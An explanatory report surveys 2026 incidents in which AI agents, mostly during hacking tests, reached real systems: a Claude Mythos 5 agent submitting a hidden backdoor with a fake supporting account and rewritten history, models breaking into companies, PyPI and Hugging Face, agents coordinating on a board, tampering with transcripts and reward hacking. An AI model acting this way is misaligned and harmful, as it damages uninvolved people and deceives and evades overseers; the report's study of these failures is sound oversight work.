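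Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they don't amount to 19 separate break-ins.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its 43 runs of Mythos 5 and in one of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models. The published account does not establish that the two models worked under matching conditions, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

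### The maintainer who refused

In the most serious case, the agent reached its target through a series of mistakes. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, reports that the agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a GitHub repository whose name matched a word from the range's fictional theme. From there it reached a second developer, whose email domain matched an address in the agent's test environment. Neither developer was connected to AISI.

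The agent concluded that if it planted a backdoor in software maintained by one of two developers, an automatic update would install it on a machine inside the range. This was wrong, but the agent pursued the plan for 34 hours. It looked up both developers, checked that an email address was in use, and worked out from past changes to the code when its target was likely to be at their computer. Then it opened a pull request that combined a real bug fix with hidden malicious code.

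A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. It went through three versions of the hidden code, replacing each one after someone caught it. It also posted from a second account, posing as an ordinary user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong, and then thanked that account from the first. The maintainer closed the pull request.

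If the maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code would have reached anyone developing the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run what it had written, and it left prompt injections where it expected other AI systems to read them. AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm, though some other actions had limited effects. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

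The maintainer could refuse the code first of all because outsiders can propose changes to a GitHub project, but only people with permission can merge them. False accounts could make the proposal look better supported than it was, but they could not get around this rule. The bug fix also gave the maintainer a real reason to accept the proposal. Automatic tests would probably not have caught the hidden code, because the agent had designed it to stay inactive while they ran.

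The rest depended on people reading carefully. AISI credits a human reviewer, and also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. The Hacker News focuses on the bystander's warning. The two reports are compatible, and in both the maintainer had to believe a sceptic over a friendly account that claimed to have checked. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A less visible project, with no bystander and a tired maintainer who wanted the bug fixed, might well have accepted the first version.

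### Why open projects are exposed

Most open-source platforms let anyone join because they depend on contributions from people their maintainers have never met. RubyGems asked new users to confirm an email address, but Kitts and colleagues report that the agents got around this check and created accounts in bulk. A person could do the same more slowly, but software that opens an account every few minutes soon creates more publishers than a small team can examine. The new accounts also have no history to help the team tell a beginner from a bot, and public warnings about known flaws don't help with a package published only minutes earlier.

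Agents have also reached platforms other than RubyGems. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package registry, during an evaluation. In May, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a little-known German wiki, while working on timed exercises in looking things up on the web. They posted there to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

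Open platforms also run code or process files sent by strangers. RubyDoc and Hugging Face's dataset workers do this, and many GitHub projects automatically run tests on proposed changes. These services save developers work, and most of what they process is harmless. But an agent in a restricted environment may be able to use them to run instructions on another computer, often one with better internet access than its own.

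Developers who close off a sandbox often leave some route to package registries, because hardly any modern software can be installed without them. A registry may therefore be one of the few outside services that a confined agent can reach. If it also accepts uploads, the agent can store data there as well as fetch it. Kitts and colleagues found that agents at RubyGems even tried to store data in the registry's webhooks, which are meant to notify other services when a package changes.

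Few people monitor these registries. RubyGems reported in its *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025), nine months before the flood, that its systems detected 70% to 80% of the packages it eventually removed. Others had to find the remaining 20% to 30%. In May 2026, registration closed a week after the earliest package the researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents, and the alarm came only when the volume was too large to miss. An agent that published one package a day might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

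Control of a widely used project can also rest with very few people. LWN describes how, in September 2025, a maintainer renamed the GitHub organisation behind RubyGems, added Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, and removed everyone else. The account comes from a document supplied by Ellen Dash, who said the other maintainers had no warning. The dispute was about who should govern the project, and it doesn't show how many people were on duty in May 2026. Haught is a paid director and Mensfeld works for a security company, so RubyGems had more professional help than many projects do, and more than the GitHub maintainer, who had help only from a bystander.

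Outsiders therefore do much of the monitoring, and they can do it only because the material is public. Anyone could read the pull request in AISI's case, including the person who raised the alarm. Another outsider, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, noticed that agents had probably been uploading to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues then reconstructed the May campaign from packages the agents had published.

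## Which companies and public bodies have agents reached?

Unlike RubyGems and GitHub, which let anyone upload code, most of the organisations in the remaining cases had not invited outsiders into their systems. They had a weak password or a forgotten application exposed to the internet, and several learned of the intrusion from the company whose model was responsible.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

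After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had entered Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the production systems of three organisations. Anthropic described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

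All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that evaluates models for AI companies. In each run, Claude was given a capture-the-flag exercise on a fictional network. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic had also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

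In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

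The second incident affected people who had nothing to do with the target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. It went to great lengths to open the account it needed, at one point trying and failing to get money for a phone number. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a scanner that checks new packages for malware, run by a security company that Claude had not known existed when it uploaded the package. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

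Early in that run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

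Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as people intend. There is a fair case for this view, since Anthropic had given the models false information about the network and they reached the internet through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. But the explanation fits the third incident better than the first, in which Opus 4.7 had worked out that the information was false and continued. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

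### The incident that the review missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January, before the other three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on another capture-the-flag exercise when it accidentally gave its target the same network address as a second machine. This made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible to finish.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, the model identified the problem and issued a command to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times, then resumed looking for a solution and reached the internet the same way as the research model in the third incident. It entered a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise, and found a password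 there that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

The model tried to stop eight times, so this is not a simple case of an agent persisting with a goal. It probably would not have broken into someone's machine if the exit had worked, but nothing forced it to do so after the exit failed.

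Anthropic missed the incident in July because the record of that run was not among the 141,006 it examined. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) explains that Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant records and noticed gaps while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic blamed its hurry to publish. It also conceded that it had too readily accepted Claude's statements about its beliefs as evidence of what it actually believed. This weakens the July account, which relied on those statements to explain why the models had attacked real companies.

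Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it found no further cases, but Mynavi News reports only that it found none as serious as the four or worse, so it may have found less serious ones. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports Anthropic's preliminary view that the January incident was no more severe than the others. It also reports that Anthropic found two faults across the incidents, in varying degrees. Claude showed "biased reasoning" when it dismissed or misread signs that it was on the live internet, and "recklessness" when it was willing to risk harm for the sake of the task. Both are faults in the model, so the September assessment blames the models more than the July post did.

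### Google's and Meta's models

Google's model Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case the fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two, it searched the web for the company's name, found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, and used those credentials to get into protected systems.

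Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of its test. Google says the model stopped by itself each time, but press reports differ on why. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that it stopped once it realised the companies were real. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that it stopped once it had confirmed it had access. The first explanation would show some judgement, while the second could mean only that Gemini had finished the job. Eastern Eye's version fits better with Adkins's remark that the events show the importance of training models "to act responsibly". Google's account is hard to check because the company has not named the companies involved or the version of Gemini.

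Google said it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a generous assessment. Gemini may well have limited the damage by stopping, but it had already entered three companies' systems from a test that should have had no internet connection.

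Irregular says it told all the affected AI companies about the fault in late July. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, so Google may have learned of its own model's May break-ins only because Anthropic had looked for such incidents.

Meta has also disclosed an incident linked to Irregular's tests. It said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, a description that also fits Anthropic's incidents. ETV Bharat and Hindustan Times include OpenAI among the companies with incidents linked to these tests, but the Hugging Face intrusion is not one of those incidents because it began in OpenAI's own research environment.

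### Government sites and OpenAI's September pause

Public bodies have had fewer recorded cases than companies. One, dated 18 June, concerns the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles public health insurance claims. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer. Probing means testing a site for a way in, and does not by itself show that the agents entered any of them.

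OpenAI disclosed the American cases in late September and paused work on its newest models within hours. The Associated Press links the pause to the disclosure in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, gives a different trigger in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools.

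OpenAI's report is the better evidence for what triggered the pause in training, though the summer's incidents may have made the company quicker to act. Querying a chatbot is minor compared with entering Hugging Face's clusters, but OpenAI had spent the two months since July tightening its controls, and an agent in training still got through them. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

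### A researcher's agent at WorkOS

An agent can also escape from a test run by someone other than an AI company. In late October, a security researcher's ARTEX agent entered WorkOS's sales application.

The agent first got into WorkOS's systems on 25 October and downloaded data in bulk on 30 October, according to menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) adds that an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system that day, after the download had finished. The data included customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and details of their conversations with sales and support staff. WorkOS found no sign that the agent had gone beyond the company's sales and support systems.

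WorkOS has acknowledged that its own weak security played a part. The application ran on an old platform with weaker protections, was open to anyone on the internet, and accepted a predictable credential that developers were meant to use only on their own machines. Nothing limited how much data a visitor could request. The company has since taken all its internally built tools off the internet. It now runs ARTEX against its own systems to look for exposed ones, Help Net Security reports.

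The researcher came forward and reported to WorkOS having deleted the data without sharing it. An outside forensic firm compared the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs and confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible. WorkOS has only the researcher's word for the deletion, which the logs cannot confirm. How the agent got out of its test environment is also not public, so it is unclear whether it broke through a barrier or, like Claude, found no barrier.

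### Agents at work for staff and customers

In incidents outside tests, agents usually have permission to use the system but do something there that nobody wanted. For example, an OpenAI model in internal use posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Developers' agents often have good reason to connect to GitHub, so a network rule that blocks the site would also block legitimate work.

In the best-known customer case, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. He made the incident public, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development and production databases. The agent crossed no technical boundary, because Replit's controls gave it unrestricted access to the database,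 but it made a change that Lemkin, as both its operator and the owner of the data, had forbidden.

Cases like these rarely come with the logs that a company assembles after a break-in, and often only the user sees the result. Developers' own reports on new models are a richer source, and they supply most of METR's collection of incidents from real use.

### What recurs, and what differs

The table lists the break-ins whose sequence of events is reasonably clear. All of them happened in 2026, during hacking tests.

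| Date | Developer and model | Setting | System reached | Who noticed | What the agent did once it could tell the system was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Test with Irregular | A third party's machine | Anthropic, in August | Called the machine part of the exercise and continued until its token budget ran out |
| Between April and July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Test with Irregular, four runs | A company's infrastructure and production database | Anthropic, in July | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
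| Between April and July | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Test with Irregular | PyPI, 15 systems that ran the package, and a security company's infrastructure | PyPI's security systems removed the package; Anthropic found the break-in in July | Suspected the truth, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
| Between April and July | Anthropic, internal research model | Test with Irregular | A company's internet-facing application | Anthropic, in July | Stopped |
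| May | Google, Gemini | Test with Irregular | Three companies' protected systems | Irregular told the AI companies in late July | Stopped, according to Google |
| 25–30 October | A security researcher using ARTEX | Benchmark test | WorkOS's internal sales application | A WorkOS employee | Not known |

Every row in the table except the last involves Irregular's test environments, so the table is poor evidence that many organisations are making the same mistake independently. Irregular and its customers made one mistake that affected several models. Anthropic and Google both describe a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and they may be describing the same exercise.

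The agents rarely needed much skill to get in. They guessed passwords, found them in files or public repositories, or used a credential that a developer had left active. Several of these break-ins would have been prevented if the owners had managed their passwords and credentials better. That would have helped the security company less, because it ran Mythos 5's package as part of its regular work of checking new packages.

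Affected organisations usually learned of the intrusions late, and from the agent's developer. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in its July post, neither had detected anything. WorkOS found the intrusion itself, but it took five days and the data had already been lost.

The cases differ most clearly in how the agents behaved once they had evidence that a target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, while the oldest in its July post was the one that knowingly carried on. The January case, which involved an even older model, fits this pattern. But the exercises were different, and the evidence that the targets were real was stronger in some than in others. The research model came across a cloud account with no link to its task, which is harder to explain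 away than a date on a clock. It had also scanned thousands of real machines and broken into one before it stopped.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, keeps the closest thing to a general list of agent incidents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

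The incidents came from three places:

- METR's own capability evaluations supplied 18. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- Public documents supplied 24, most of which METR believes happened in real use. An AI agent searched for them, and METR kept every one that its source described in enough detail.
- Companies taking part in the assessment supplied the other two anonymously.

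Of the 24 public incidents, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company issues with new models, and three are from one OpenAI blog post. Anthropic published more incidents in a form that METR could use, so the counts don't measure how often Claude misbehaves compared with OpenAI's models.

The list also covers slightly different behavior from unintended access. It includes agents that faked results, which can happen without entering another system, and it leaves out the Anthropic break-ins from the July post. Some of those break-ins might not qualify anyway, because METR looks for agents that knowingly exceeded their limits, and the research model stopped when it understood where it was.

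METR grades each case on overreach, meaning how far beyond its limits the agent knowingly went, and on deception. It found elements of both in 25 of the 44 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that had concealed its actions well would probably not be on the list, and METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

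### Why the cases give no rate

METR's list can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents per run, because it doesn't give the number of runs that could have produced them, and METR chose many of the incidents because they were interesting. The table has a similar problem, because its cases became public only when a developer searched its records, a newspaper found out or a researcher admitted what had happened. The number of runs that ended the same way without anyone noticing is unknown.

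Anthropic does give totals, but dividing the number of incidents by them is of little use. Three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000, while four in the wider search of 481 million records come to about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than two thousand times lower because Anthropic searched many more records, not because the models became safer between July and September.

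The incidents happened when an agent had a hacking task, a target that was hard or impossible to reach, and open internet access. The incident rate is better calculated over the runs that met all three conditions than over either total, and the number of such runs could be small. Four of the six runs from the July post came from a single exercise, which suggests that the danger was concentrated in a few badly built tests rather than spread across all 141,006 runs.

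The UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 give a rate, because the institute counted both the runs with unsanctioned actions and the total runs. But that rate applies only to one kind of hacking exercise. A customer's agent fixing a web page works under very different conditions, so the rate is almost no help in estimating how often that agent will reach systems beyond its scope.

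## Why do agents go beyond what they were asked to do?

An agent in a hacking test can end up on a stranger's server because its target is unreachable and its internet connection is open. Those conditions don't explain as well why it continues there, sometimes after working out whose server it is. Most of the evidence on causes comes from the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved as well as the records of what they did that week.

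### Tasks with no proper solution

No model had solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

Wijk and colleagues describe how an agent looks for ways to cheat the scoring system when it can get no further with the flaw it is supposed to use. Because its task concerns a flaw in existing software, it often thinks of downloading another version of the program or looking up attack instructions. It goes to the package server for either one, and there it may come across other agents' messages.

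The 93% probably overstates the effect of impossibility itself. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that can't keeps working until its budget runs out. Agents with unsolved tasks therefore had more time to find the board.

### Long budgets

OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to see how much the models could do. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on. According to IT Brief UK, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a similar explanation for its own July incident, saying that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes its operators had not foreseen.

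More reasoning does not seem to cause overreach everywhere. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort and reports no consistent effect on how often they exceeded their permissions. The length of the task may matter more, because an agent that works on a problem for days has many more chances to try to get past an access restriction than one that thinks hard about a short task.

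### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it achieves the measured result of a task in a way the task's designer did not intend. The habit can form during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a cheat that produces that result scores as well as an honest solution.

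OpenAI found this example in the training of the models involved in the July intrusion:

1. OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden original and check whether its own version gave the same outputs.
2. The agent noticed a flaw in the set-up that let it write files into the environment that held the original.
3. It used the flaw to reach the original program and copied it exactly into its submission.
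4. The submission earned a reward.
5. Training then made the model more likely to behave that way again.

OpenAI's other findings suggest that rewards like this may strengthen a broad habit of searching the environment for workarounds, not just one narrow trick. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and give it a specific "updated" time, which the interface had no way to set. After exploring its environment, the agent took full control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased during the run.

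The timing is good circumstantial evidence that training encouraged the behaviour, but it comes from part of one run. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without those rewards to learn how much they contributed. The vast majority of the cheating was less dramatic and involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI acknowledges that it often wants agents to find shortcuts, and a developer that penalised every unexpected approach would probably get a less useful agent.

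The agents' conduct in July seems to result from training on scores. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their records showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. The agents had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that their transcripts would be checked, but OpenAI never implemented such a check. So they went to great lengths to satisfy a grader they had imagined, rather than simply taking the easiest path to the real reward.

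### Messages from other agents

The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them got a Hugging Face worker to disclose its files. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, each of which could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
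|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, only a quarter of the agents seem to have joined because of an assignment. The board apparently mattered more as a place where hundreds of stuck agents learned about an opening they could all use.

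Some agents did put the group ahead of themselves. Some experiments could crash the agent running them or ruin its chance of finishing its task. For these, coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of budget. One agent promised to take part and then hesitated. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent then decided that the rational choice was to "sacrifice".

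Reward hacking alone does not explain this well, because the agents were giving up their own chance of a reward. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that this habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. Agents left notes on shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

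Messages could also restrain agents. One agent discovered that the Modal customer's application had access to email credentials and considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c, which had found the exposed tokens and uploaded the first malicious dataset, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

### Tests that leave real systems in reach

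Test designers also contributed by misjudging what their agents could reach. Anthropic thought that Irregular's exercises had no internet connection, and OpenAI thought that its package server blocked access to the internet. AISI deliberately left the internet open in July, with the hacking filters off. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* repeats the institute's description of the resulting attacks as "unprompted", while Willison calls them "entirely unsurprising" given those two settings. Both descriptions are fair, since nobody asked for the attacks but AISI had removed two of the safeguards that would normally have stopped them.

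Careful designers can leave openings too. AISI built Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router still let a model pass off its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The opening was within the simulation, so it made the exercise easier but did no damage outside it.

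Mistakes like these determine whose systems an agent can reach. They explain much of an incident when the agent believes it is still in a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 came to believe when it published its package on PyPI, but much less when the agent knows it is acting on real systems.

### Whether the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues ran automatic searches over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that agents often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended. The researchers saw no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

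The agents rarely considered alerting humans to what other agents were doing. A search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found ten possible cases. Some were false alarms, which left between three and six, and none of those agents alerted a human. According to the AI system that analysed these cases, some agents thought reporting wasn't their task and others saw no easy way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one of them reasoned about what it called a massive security breach. A few took their concerns to the message board as if it were the proper authority.

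Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. One agent refused to take part at all. It saw that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. A different agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It held back on ethical grounds but kept using credentials it had no right to.

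An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what caused its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the searching, also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have chosen anecdotes that are too favorable to the agents. This bias makes the researchers unlikely to have exaggerated how much the agents knew.

The lack of a reporting route is the easiest part of the problem to fix. A harness could give every agent a tool to stop work and contact a person. This might not be enough, because the agents that wrote about having nobody to tell did not look for a way to reach anyone.

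### How often agents overstep in experiments

In a preliminary finding, OpenAI reports that attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it used the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from Codex, its coding product. The baseline was the lighter, generic set of instructions it uses to evaluate research models. If the result holds up, it shows that a model's set-up can change its behaviour enormously while the model stays the same.

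A hundredfold reduction can still leave a problem at OpenAI's scale. In July, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack. A reduction of that size would have left seven, and the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets required only one. This is only an illustration, since a smaller group might never have got that far. The test also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the reduction.

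AISI tested more directly whether models would attack bystanders. It simulated the conditions of its July incident with two older models and GPT-6 Astra, which had not yet been publicly released. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the sandbox had no internet access and that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra then proposed attacking software outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to submit and support it, and sent harmless contributions first to win the simulated reviewer's trust.

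Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

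Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but asking is an improvement only if somebody is there to refuse. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's system card for Astra includes these findings but its launch announcement does not.

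The 29.2% does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because AISI had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour and started from a situation in which a model had already gone wrong. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model might have tried and failed. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks the targets are real. It might attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it suspects a test, so the effect could raise or lower the rate.

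Three academic benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover ordinary work as well as hacking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* takes its limits on what agents may do from real incidents and applies them to 286 tasks. Running each task once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses gave 6,864 runs. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of the delegated tasks. They did so about as often when no direct harm followed as when it did, so a test that checks only for damage would miss many cases. Ordinary pressures in the task caused more overstepping than malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Agents kept within their limits better when they asked the person in charge before finishing.

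*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 25,207 runs by 13 models. An agent counts as drifting if it reads data or uses tools beyond its permission, expands the task, or keeps working after it should have stopped. Fixed rules detected the drift, and a language model judged whether the agent succeeded. The most capable models drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. On 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without drift, so most of these tasks could be completed within the agent's permission.

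This weakens the case that impossible tasks are the main cause. But the researchers had removed tasks where agents complied trivially and tasks that forced them to drift, so the remaining tasks were unusually tempting. Much of what the researchers counted, such as working past the end of a task, is also far milder than entering a stranger's system.

Benchmark results are mixed on whether more capable models overstep more. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, which tested models with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), drift increased with capability. *ScopeBench* measured what each security agent could do with no stated limits, then how well it kept to limits. Models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they kept to them. Very small models may overstep less partly because they find fewer ways to do it. Among models of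 similar ability, training and instructions probably matter more. If so, developers can improve an agent's restraint without making it less capable.

### A rare confluence or a warning

OpenAI describes the July intrusion as misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". In that scenario, models faced impossible tasks, persisted for a long time, and sent messages that drew other models away from their goals.

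Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, sees what happened in July as a warning about the models themselves, though she is not speaking for METR. In the reward hacks that were public six months earlier, a single agent would typically edit a test or open an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs, and they tried to hide what they had done. Cotra thinks this is more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden, unauthorised operation running at such a company.

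The conditions OpenAI cites help explain the size of the intrusion. Without a shared board, hundreds of agents could hardly have joined one attack, and if every task had been solvable, far fewer would have looked for a way out. But it is hard to accept that these conditions were "rare", because more than a fifth of the benchmark was unsolved, OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, and its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. OpenAI also found that probing increased during training, which suggests that the models already had a tendency to probe before the July test.

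Cotra's forecast goes well beyond the July evidence. She acknowledges that the agents made little effort to deceive people, and most of their projects served the narrow aim of passing a test. "More than halfway" is her impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance. Her narrower claim that the models themselves are part of the problem has better support, because agents in the benchmarks exceeded their permissions even without a message board or a run lasting several days, and in AISI's simulation the newest model did so most often.

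An experiment could separate the two readings by removing OpenAI's conditions one at a time. Researchers would run the same model on solvable tasks only, then with no way to contact other agents, then with a short budget. If attacks on outside systems nearly disappeared whenever one condition was missing, OpenAI's reading would look right. If agents went on breaking out, the fault would lie more with the model. Testing earlier versions of the model from the same training run would show whether the tendency grew with the rewards for probing. OpenAI could also publish how often its agents probe forbidden systems during ordinary training, and how many runs it searched.

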